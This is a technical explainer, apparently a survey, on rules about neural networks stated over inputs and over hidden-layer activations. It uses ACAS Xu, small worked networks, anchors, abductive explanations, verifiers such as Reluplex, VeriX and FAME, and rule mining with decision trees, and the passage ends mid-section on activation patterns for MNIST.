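# Rules for neural networks stated over inputs and over hidden-layer activations: explanation and verification

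## What a rule about a neural network is, and where it can be stated

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical steps with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. The result often works well, but nobody can tell by reading the parameters what the network will do with a new input. Rules are one response to that problem. A rule about a network is a statement of the form "whenever this condition holds, the output has that property". People use such rules to explain a network's outputs and to verify the network, which means proving that it never misbehaves in some specified way. The condition can be stated over the raw input, such as pixels, sensor readings or words (an input rule), or over values that the network computes on the way to its output (a hidden-layer rule).

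ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that runs on 45 small networks. Each network takes five readings (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. When the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, the network's advisory is "clear of conflict". *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) gives two rules for an output of this kind, one over the inputs and one over the hidden neurons. The input rule is that at this distance and these two angles, the advisory is clear of conflict whatever the speeds. This makes sense because two aircraft flying away from each other are safe at any speed. The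 neuron rule is that the advisory is clear of conflict whenever certain neurons in the second hidden layer are on and certain others are off. The input rule is easy to check against common sense, but it fixes three readings at exact values, so hardly any real encounter satisfies it. The neuron rule's condition held for 51,704 of the 384,221 inputs the team had collected, but it would be meaningless to a pilot.

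### Layers, neurons and a network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the sum z. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its value is positive and off when it is zero. Many hidden-layer rules use only an activation pattern, a list of which chosen neurons are on and which are off.

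Whether a person can see what a network computes depends a good deal on its weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a layout with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. With weights of 0, 1 and −1, the network computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, because max(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. With weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, the same layout outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). This second network seems to approximate the maximum, but three outputs are not enough to confirm that, and neither is inspecting the weights.

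A slightly larger network, from Gopinath and colleagues, shows both kinds of rule at once. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and all its biases are zero:

- first hidden layer: a = max(0, x1 − x2) and b = max(0, x1 + x2)
- second hidden layer: c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- outputs: y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c

The network picks class 1 when y1 > y2, and class 2 when y2 > y1. For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives a = max(0, 2) = 2 and b = max(0, 0) = 0. The second layer gives c = max(0, 1) = 1 and d = max(0, −1) = 0. The outputs are y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, so the network picks class 1. For this input, a and c are on, and b and d are off.

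Here are two rules that account for this choice:

- Input rule: if x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then the network picks class 1.
- Hidden-layer rule: if c is on and d is off, then the network picks class 1.

The "if" part of a rule is its precondition, and the "then" part is its postcondition. A rule for a network N has the form Pre(x) ⇒ Post(N(x)) for every input x. It does not restrict the network's output for inputs that fail the precondition.

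Both rules are true. If x1 − x2 is positive and x1 + x2 is not, then a = x1 − x2 and b = 0. Then c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0, so y1 = c is positive and y2 = −c is negative. The hidden-layer rule already assumes that c is positive and d is zero, so its proof needs only the last step.

### Tested, proved, required

The sentence "if the condition holds, the network picks class 1" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

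Saying that a rule holds may mean only that it held on the data someone tried. Many examples use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixel values and one of ten labels. Networks for MNIST can be small enough to permit proofs, but a condition on 784 pixels is hard for a person to take in. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that collects neuron values on a dataset and learns rules from them. In one of its MNIST rules, the precondition is a set of on/off states for fifteen neurons in a late layer, and the postcondition is that the network correctly recognises a 2. The rule held for all 917 training images that satisfied the precondition, but for only 94.66% of the held-out images that did.

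A proof is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input that satisfies the precondition, including untested ones. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even this many cannot rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

Neither tests nor proofs establish that a network ought to behave as a rule describes. Katz and colleagues checked a rule that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found counterexamples on 35 of the networks. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, which can outweigh "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. The rule was therefore dropped and the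 networks were left unchanged. Another rule said that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. This rule also had a counterexample, which exposed a mismatch with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace, and the team planned to retrain the network. In both cases the evidence was an input that broke a rule, and whether to change the rule or the network depended on people's view of how the system should behave.

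For many tasks, nobody can write down the full requirement. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier, where it is enormously difficult to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who managed it "probably would not need a neural network anymore". People can usually write down only partial requirements, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label, or that a loan decision should not depend on gender. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that verification needs a definition, but people turn to machine learning precisely where they lack one. They propose learning the specification from the network's own activation patterns.

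### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Five inputs to the small network are enough to illustrate the three measures that recur in experiments on rules. Gopinath and colleagues used these inputs in 2019 to show how a program can learn a rule from data.

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | c | d | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
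| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Coverage is the share of relevant inputs that satisfy a rule's precondition. The input rule above applies to two of the five inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), so its coverage is 40%. The number of inputs a rule applies to, here 2, is usually called its support. Recall is the share of inputs in a class that the rule applies to, which is two out of three for class 1. The hidden-layer rule applies to those two inputs and (1, 0), so its support is 3 and its recall is 100%.

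A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying its precondition for which its postcondition also holds. Both rules have been proved, so both have 100% precision. A looser rule, "if a is on, then class 1", applies to four of the inputs and is right about all of them except (4, 3), so its precision is 75%.

The fidelity of a set of rules that assigns an output to every input is how often that output matches the network's. The set "class 1 if a is on, otherwise class 2" matches on four inputs out of five, so its fidelity is 80%. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the output is correct, so if a network mistakes a 7 for a 1, a set of rules with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake.

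High precision or a proof can make a rule look more useful than it is. In the small network, c is on only when a > 0.4b, and d is on only when a < 0.2b, so the two are never on together. The rule "if c and d are both on, then class 2" is therefore true of every input but applies to none. Checking the rule's coverage, which is zero, shows this immediately.

### What a verifier does, and why it is slow

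A verifier is a program that tries to prove a rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The verifier proves the rule for every input that satisfies the precondition, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A correct result earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong result loses 150.

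A verifier proves a rule by showing that no input breaks it. This is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, each step of the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input breaks the rule. But such an input could occur under any combination of states. The small network has four ReLU neurons and so 16 combinations, some of them impossible. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. A good verifier rules out most of these in groups, without checking each one. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, often had to try both states for only about a tenth of the neurons before the states of all the others were determined.

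No method is likely to decide quickly, for every ReLU network, whether some input that meets given linear conditions leads to an output that meets others, because this problem is NP-hard. "NP-hard" means that a method fast on every instance would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and Katz and colleagues argued that the network problem is NP-hard by turning such formulas into networks. The clause "p or q or r", with each letter standing for 0 or 1, becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes the values of all the clauses add up to the number of clauses.

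The argument had gaps, partly because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired it and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs the network has. A hidden-layer rule whose precondition fixes neurons as on or off removes some of the choices that make the search long.

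NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular rules can be much easier to verify. The benchmarks in the 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones, and the two can give different results very close to a boundary. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, but the 2026 organisers required the input to satisfy the precondition exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the precondition changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original rule while another found a counterexample to the loosened one, and both would count as correct.

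### Four questions

In the small network, the choice between an input rule and a hidden-layer rule hardly matters, because each fits on one line and has a proof of two or three steps. The choice matters more with 784 pixels or 300 neurons. An input rule, such as an abductive explanation (a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the output), may fix only a handful of input values and still apply to almost no inputs. A hidden-layer rule may apply to thousands of inputs but mean nothing to the person who has to rely on it. Both kinds of rule therefore need to be judged on whether people can read them, how many inputs they cover, whether anyone can prove them, and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the computation that produces the output rather than only agreeing with the result.

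## Rules over inputs

The precondition of an input rule can restrict every input a little, or it can hold a few inputs fixed and leave the rest alone. Work on explanation and verification uses four main forms:

| Form | What the precondition demands | How firmly the output follows |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | Each input lies between limits that a person chose | Proved for every such input |
| L-infinity ball | Each input value lies within ε of its value in a reference input | Proved for every such input |
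| Anchor | A few features meet conditions that one particular input meets | Estimated to hold for, say, 95% of sampled inputs |
| Abductive explanation | A few features keep the exact values they have in one particular input | Proved for every permitted value of the other features |

### Ranges and balls

A range rule puts a lower and an upper limit on each input, so its precondition describes a box. For the small two-input network, one such rule is "if x1 is between 0.5 and 1, and x2 is between −1 and −0.5, then class 1". Everywhere in this box, x1 − x2 is at least 1 and x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, so a is at least 1 and b is at most 0.5. Then c is at least 0.4 and d is zero, so the network predicts class 1.

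Engineers can write range rules directly when the inputs have a physical meaning. One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues checked on the ACAS Xu networks concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself:

*If distance ≥ D, own speed ≥ V and intruder's speed ≤ W, then the score of "clear of conflict" is below T.*

D, V, W and T are fixed numbers, and the two angles can take any value. In these networks the lowest score is best, so the rule keeps the score for "clear of conflict" from being too high when the intruder is far away. Reluplex proved the rule for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. Under another rule, the advisory must be "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex took more than five hours to prove this rule for a single network.

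A rule can also use a ball, which is defined by a reference input v and a radius ε. The person choosing ε does not have to know what any single input means. This helps with photographs, because nobody could write a useful range for each pixel. The rule's precondition is that |x_j − v_j| ≤ ε for every input j, and its postcondition is usually that the network assigns x the same class as v. If a verifier proves the rule, the network is locally robust at v. The ball is a box, so a verifier treats it exactly like a set of ranges.

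A rule over a larger ball is stronger but takes longer to prove. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test five radii around each of five arbitrary input points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, Reluplex proved the rule for a radius of 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. At another, it proved the rule for all five radii, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. In the small network, the ball around (1, −1) is safe for every radius below 1, because x1 stays positive and x2 stays negative. At a radius of 1, the ball includes (0, 0), where the two classes tie.

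A ball means that the output is stable near v, but it treats all the inputs alike, so it doesn't show which ones the output depends on. Anchors and abductive explanations are both meant to identify those inputs.

### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) start from one input and look for a few conditions, called an anchor, that are nearly enough to determine the network's output. In one example, a network labels the film review "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". As long as both are present, the label almost always stays positive when the other words change.

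To make "almost always" exact, the method needs a distribution D of altered versions of the input v. A set of conditions A is an anchor if v satisfies A, and

P( N(z) = N(v) ) ≥ τ, for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy A.

The left-hand side is the precision of A under D. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. How they draw z depends on the data. For text, they replace the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For a table of personal records, they keep the features named in A and take the rest of the row from real data. For images, they keep some patches and lay another photograph over the rest. They concede that these images are quite unrealistic.

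The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. The program estimates each candidate's precision by running the network on samples, drawing more samples where candidates are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates for the next round. Of the rules that meet the precision threshold with high confidence, it returns the one with the largest coverage under D. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that it takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

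On held-out data, anchors for a network with two layers of 50 neurons had an average precision of 95.6% for predicting income, 93.4% for re-offending and 96.7% for loan outcomes. A typical anchor on the re-offending data applied to only 1.1% of the held-out cases. Anchors become long when the input is near a decision boundary. One model gave a person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including country, race, age band, education and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues say that users learn little from such an anchor except that the input was near the boundary.

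### How good are the estimates?

An anchor's precision is estimated from samples. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues compared such estimates with near-exact counts. They used binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, because these translate exactly into logical formulas. They combined the network's formula with one for the anchor. A program then counted the combinations of feature values that satisfy the anchor, and how many of these the network assigns to the predicted class. The second count divided by the first is the anchor's precision over all combinations. The counting was approximate, but its error was typically a few percent in studies of the program.

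They did this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The Anchor program reported an average precision of over 0.99. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for re-offending and 0.34 for income, which would put the real precision of the income anchors at roughly 0.65. Counting only combinations that differed from the original input in at most half of the remaining features reduced the gaps to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

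Some of each gap comes from comparing different populations rather than from sampling error. The count gives every combination of features the same weight, including a person listed as both a husband and female, while Anchor fills in the other features from real records. The drop from 0.34 to 0.20 on the income data came only from changing which inputs count, which suggests that the difference in populations explains a large part of the gap. However, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that the Anchor program can also generate samples from outside the input distribution. It is safest to assume that an anchor's "99%" means little without a statement of which inputs it covers.

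*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied exact reasoning to Anchor's output for boosted decision trees, which are easier to analyse than networks. It classed 99.4% of the explanations on the re-offending data as "optimistic", meaning that the model did not follow them for every input they covered, but only 3.0% on a lending dataset. Anchors are designed to allow some exceptions, so failing a test of certainty is not a serious fault. But a user who reads an anchor as a guarantee would be wrong nearly every time on the first dataset and rarely on the second, and could not tell from the anchor alone which case applied.

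### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation allows no exceptions. Let v be an input to the network N, let F be the set of permitted inputs, and let S be some of the features. S is sufficient if

for every x in F: if x_j = v_j for every j in S, then N(x) = N(v).

S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed. The full set of features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves only v, so at least one explanation exists.

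Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any permitted value, and ask a verifier whether the output can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
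4. Move on to the next feature, and stop when each has had one turn.

Each feature needs to be tested only once. A counterexample found when few features are free still exists when more are free, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on can't be freed later. If the verifier returns no answer for a feature, it is safe to keep that feature fixed, because the resulting set of fixed features is still sufficient, though it may include some that aren't needed.

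In the small network, the input v = (1, −1) gets class 1. Suppose x1 ranges over [−0.9, 1] and x2 over [−1, 1]. We first free x1 and keep x2 = −1. Then x1 + x2 is never positive, so b = 0, while a = x1 + 1 is at least 0.1. This makes c at least 0.05 and d zero, so the network always predicts class 1 and x1 can stay free. If we also free x2, the verifier can return the counterexample (1, 1), where a = 0 and b = 2. There c = 0 and d = 0.2, so the network predicts class 2. This means x2 has to stay fixed, and the explanation is "x2 = −1". Freeing x2 first gives the same explanation, because fixing only x1 = 1 still allows the counterexample (1, 1).

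The order in which the algorithm tries to free features often affects the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that takes two integers and outputs 2 if neither is positive, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it outputs 1, and fixing either number at its value is enough to guarantee that output. The algorithm therefore frees whichever number it tries first and keeps the other as the explanation. The example also shows why a program can't save time by testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that passed. Both numbers would pass, but freeing both can change the output.

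A contrastive explanation shows how the output could have been different. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can alter the output. In the integer example that set is both numbers, and for the small network it is x2. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the output could change while every feature in the abductive explanation stayed fixed, but fixing those features guarantees the output. Some algorithms use this connection to list all the explanations of both kinds.

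A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. Deletion needs one verifier call per feature, but finding the explanation with the fewest features can take exponentially many calls. On a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, Ignatiev and colleagues got an average of 5.15 features from deletion and 4.86 from a search for the smallest explanation, which took about twice as long. On three other datasets, the search for smallest explanations did not finish all the samples within half an hour. Deletion looks like the better choice because the search reduces the number of features so little.

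Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. On the smaller datasets, with 9 to 32 features each, explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. For MNIST networks that told two digits apart, an explanation took about 53 seconds and kept 64% of the 784 pixels, or around 500. Many of the kept pixels were in odd places because the algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed pixels at the top of the picture and kept those at the bottom. Such an explanation is logically correct, but they admit that it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit. Trying the pixels far from the centre first gave more sensible pictures.

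### Explaining image classifiers with a verifier

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) takes the permitted inputs F to be a ball around v, so a "free" pixel can move by at most ε rather than take any value. The algorithm is again deletion, and it visits pixels in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each one. In the paper's nine-pixel illustration, the verifier finds that pixels 1, 2 and 3 can be free together, but it finds a counterexample when pixel 4 is added. The algorithm ends up keeping pixels 4, 5 and 8. Each kept pixel comes with the counterexample that stopped it from being freed, which is a nearby image that the network classifies differently. The verifier has to find these images anyway, so they need no extra computation.

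The explanation of a handwritten 2 contained most of the white stroke but also some of the black background. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network can rule out a 0 or a 3 only by detecting that certain places are empty. A person choosing the important parts of the image would probably have left out the background.

The bottleneck is the number of verifier queries. Verifiers have handled some very large networks, but usually for one query at a time, and plain deletion needs 784 queries for an MNIST image. Recent work aims to use fewer queries or make each one easier to answer. VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, tests whole groups of pixels and splits a group only when the proof fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for explanations on a simplified version of the network and restores detail where the simplification is too coarse. The queries differ only in which features are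 fixed, so *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lets a verifier reuse what it learned from one query in the next.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once with a single calculation. For each rival class, its program computes a linear upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the winner's. This limit leaves some slack at the unchanged image, and each freed pixel uses up part of that slack in the worst case. A set of pixels can be freed together if no rival's slack runs out. In one example, the slack is 10 for the first rival and 20 for the second, and three pixels would use up (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). The program frees the third pixel first because it uses the smallest share of the slack, at most 30% for either rival. Freeing the first pixel as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, which are within the limits.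 Adding the second pixel would bring the first total to 12, so that pixel stays fixed. The program then recomputes the limits for a smaller region, where they are tighter, and tries again.

These limits overestimate the danger, so a pixel that stays fixed may not be needed. An exact verifier can check the remaining fixed pixels and remove those that aren't needed. The table gives average explanation sizes and times per image from the experiments of Boumazouza and colleagues, with ε = 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. The neuron counts follow from the network layouts.

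| Network | Hidden neurons | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 20 | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 840 | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 20 | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,116 | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

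On its own, FAME is much faster than VeriX+ and produces smaller explanations on three of the four networks. On the other network its explanations are larger, despite the general claim that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations". The small size of the networks is more notable. Two have only 20 hidden neurons, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only ten kinds of sign.

The largest network in the study was ResNet-2B, a compact image classifier for everyday objects, with five convolutional layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME needed about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU, even though each pixel could change by only 2/255 of its range. A single round freed five or six of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 on average. Boumazouza and colleagues also report 241 for the full procedure, without explaining why it is lower. On either figure,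 the explanation contains more than half of the pixels. Without an exact verifier, nobody can determine how many of those are needed.

Another approach is to build networks that are easier to explain. *FAME* notes that with only two classes and a linear limit, a program can find the best set of features to free by sorting them by the effect of freeing each one, because these effects add up. Neural additive models have this additive structure because they compute a separate function of each feature and sum the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares minimal and smallest explanations for such models. Because features cannot interact before the final sum, these models are a poor fit for raw pixels.

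### What "whatever the other features are" includes

An abductive explanation guarantees the network's prediction for every permitted combination of the features it leaves free, and most combinations of pixels look like static. If some pattern of static changes the prediction to a 3, the verifier must keep enough pixels fixed to exclude it, so inputs that never occur can make an explanation large.

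A single point can double the size of an explanation. In the small network, x2 = −1 was sufficient for class 1 while x1 stayed at or above −0.9. If x1 can go down to −1, the point (−1, −1) becomes a possible input. All four neurons are off there and the two classes tie, so x2 = −1 no longer guarantees class 1. The explanation must now include both x1 and x2, however unlikely that point is, because the verifier does not take probability into account.

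Some of the size comes from the shapes of the digits rather than from unnatural inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the area covered by a 1 often lies inside the area covered by a 3. To guarantee a 1, the explanation therefore has to include pixels away from the stroke and require them to be dark, and a shorter explanation would leave out this fact about digits.

One option is to shrink the region, as VeriX does. This cannot make the smallest sufficient set of features larger, because a set that is sufficient in a large region is also sufficient in any smaller region around v. Smaller regions probably account for some of the drop from 64% of the pixels in the 2018 experiments to 29% for the fully connected digit network in *FAME*, though the networks and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

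Limiting changes to ε weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.05, a black pixel can turn only very slightly grey, so the explanation doesn't cover a white line drawn through it. The rule also applies to fewer inputs, because an image must match v exactly on the kept pixels and to within ε on the rest. Someone also has to choose ε. If the network is robust in the whole ball, no pixels need to be kept and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues recommend a larger ε in that case, and the averages in *FAME* leave out such images.

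The other reply is to keep the large region but weight its inputs by how likely they are. Anchors do this by sampling. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses exact reasoning and requires the output to hold with a stated probability, but for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and graph-based classifiers, all much simpler than neural networks. This approach needs an explicit distribution over inputs, which may be feasible for a table of loan applications. Narodytska and colleagues doubt that a logical formula can describe even the set of valid images, let alone how likely each one is.

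A probabilistic guarantee can also miss important cases. Wu and colleagues imagine a skin-disease classifier that gives different diagnoses to patients with the same lesions but different skin tones, and an explanation that mentions only the lesions. If most of the sampled patients have similar skin tones, the explanation can still reach 95% precision. An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the distribution, so for security, a proof over a region is worth having even when most of the inputs in it are noise. A distribution seems better for describing what a network does with ordinary inputs, provided that people report which one they used.

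Neither reply makes the features easier to understand. Canizales and colleagues object that pixels often lack conceptual meaning, and proving that a list of 225 pixels is sufficient, and that none can be removed, does not address this objection.

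## Rules over hidden-layer activations

Two handwritten 1s can differ in hundreds of pixels and still switch on nearly the same neurons, so a single condition on neurons can apply to both. From least to most expressive, such a condition can be an on/off pattern, a set of thresholds on neuron values, or a constraint along a direction in activation space.

### Patterns, thresholds and directions

An activation pattern lists some neurons and whether each is on or off. An input follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron in its listed state, regardless of the other neurons. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) chose this form because on/off states are easy to compute and group together inputs that the network processes in the same way.

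An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron is on. In the small network with neurons a, b, c and d, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both switch on a and b, so no on/off pattern over the first layer can separate them, although the network assigns the first to class 1 and the second to class 2. A threshold on b can separate them, because b is 1 for the first input and 7 for the second. The rule "if a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 2, then class 1" holds for every input. The network picks class 1 exactly when c is on, which happens exactly when a > 0.4b, and any input that meets the rule's conditions satisfies this because a is at least 1 and 0.4b is at most 0.8.

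Thresholds still treat each neuron separately. The rule above misses the input (10, 0), which also belongs to class 1, because a and b are both 10 there. Raising the limit on b would not solve the problem, since the amount of b that is compatible with class 1 grows with a. A condition on a direction can express this trade-off. It takes a weighted sum of the neuron values and compares it with a threshold t:

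w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ > t,

where h₁ to hₖ are the values in one layer and the weights w define the direction. With weights 1 and −0.4 and t = 0, the condition is a − 0.4b > 0, which is true of every class 1 input and no others. When the weights are chosen to represent something people can name, such as stripes or wheels, the direction is called a concept vector.

Every ReLU neuron already tests a direction in the previous layer. For example, neuron c is on exactly when 0.5a − 0.2b > 0, which is the same condition as a − 0.4b > 0. A rule about directions therefore adds something only when no neuron in the next layer already computes the useful combination. Such a rule is also harder to find than one about single neurons, because there are infinitely many possible weights. The three search methods below all work with individual neurons.

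### Learning rules with a decision tree

Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from one layer at a time with a decision tree, a classifier that asks a sequence of yes/no questions:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record which neurons in the layer are on, along with the predicted class.
2. Train a tree to predict the class from these states. Each question is whether one particular neuron is on.
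3. Follow every path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and write down the answers as a pattern.
4. Keep the pattern only if the leaf is pure, meaning that all the examples that reach it have the same class.
5. Sort the remaining patterns by support and, if a proof is needed, pass them to a verifier.

The five inputs introduced earlier, grouped by their first-layer states, give this table:

| a | b | Inputs | Predicted class |
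|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | (0, −1) and (1, −1) | 1 for both |
| on | on | (1, 0) and (4, 3) | 1 for the first, 2 for the second |
| off | on | (0, 1) | 2 |

Gopinath and colleagues obtain the rule "if a is on and b is off, then class 1" from this data. The middle row is impure, so it gives no rule.

A pure leaf can still give a false rule. Tree-learning programs usually start with the most informative question, which here is whether b is on. Both examples with b off are in class 1, so the program would stop there and return "if b is off, then class 1". The rule fits all the data but is wrong for (−1, −1), where all four neurons are off and the classes tie.

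When the verifier finds a counterexample, the 2019 method strengthens the rule by also fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the rule's supporting inputs. Here a is on for both supporting inputs, so the program adds "a is on" and gets the true rule. If the stronger rule also fails, the program fixes the whole layer to the states produced by one supporting input, and if that fails too, it discards the pattern. The program could instead add the counterexample to the data and train a new tree, but this might take too many verifier calls.

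Mining rules is faster than proving them. On an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, training the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. But the trees produce many rules. For "clear of conflict" alone, they yielded 3,923 patterns in the third layer and 834 in the fifth.

Prophecy, a tool that Gopinath and colleagues released in 2025, implements this method as a command-line program. It can also learn thresholds, and its postcondition can be any property the user can check on each example. For a network that estimates the noise of an aerofoil, they mined rules for when the estimate is within 0.192 of the true value. For a digit classifier, one rule with seven threshold conditions predicted that the network would be wrong. The network misclassified all 54 training images that met these conditions, and about 80% of the test images that did.

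The user has to choose the layer. Another Prophecy rule predicts that the classifier will correctly recognise a 5, and it was right about every test image it applied to. But its conditions are on the last layer, which has ten neurons for the ten digits, and one condition is that neuron 5 exceeds 2,202.6. This neuron is presumably the network's score for a 5, in which case the rule mostly restates how the network picks its answer. According to the 2019 paper, rules from a layer too close to the output can become uninteresting in this way.

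Mining from a very large layer has the opposite problem, because some neurons will match the labels by chance. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to find out when it would confuse cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer. The tree took only 81 seconds to produce a rule for correct classifications, which had six threshold conditions and was right about all 277 training images it applied to. On test images, its precision was 67%. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule was no better than chance. The matching rule for mistakes had a precision of 36%, against 33% for the whole test set. With about 350 training images and 263,168 values to choose from, a rule that is right about every training image it applies to is very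 weak evidence, though Gopinath and colleagues write that these rules "show potential".

### Counting the neurons that a class has in common

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a single pattern that most inputs of a class follow. Their method needs neither a tree nor a verifier. For each neuron, the program counts how many training inputs of the class switch it on, and compares the share with a number δ between 0.5 and 1:

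- If the neuron is on for at least a share δ of the inputs, list it as on.
- If it is on for at most 1 − δ of them, list it as off.
- Otherwise, leave it free.

If δ were 0.5 or less, the same neuron could end up in both lists.

In the small network, the three class 1 inputs are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Neurons a and c are on for all three, d is on for none, and b is on for one. With δ = 1, the pattern is "a on, c on, d off", and all three inputs follow it. With δ = 0.6, b also counts as off because it is on for only one of the three inputs. This adds the condition "b off" to the pattern, and (1, 0) no longer follows it.

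Lowering δ therefore makes the pattern stricter, although Geng and colleagues call the result a "relaxed" pattern. What relaxes is the agreement that each neuron needs in order to enter the pattern. More neurons qualify, so fewer inputs satisfy every condition. Adding up their results for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
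|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

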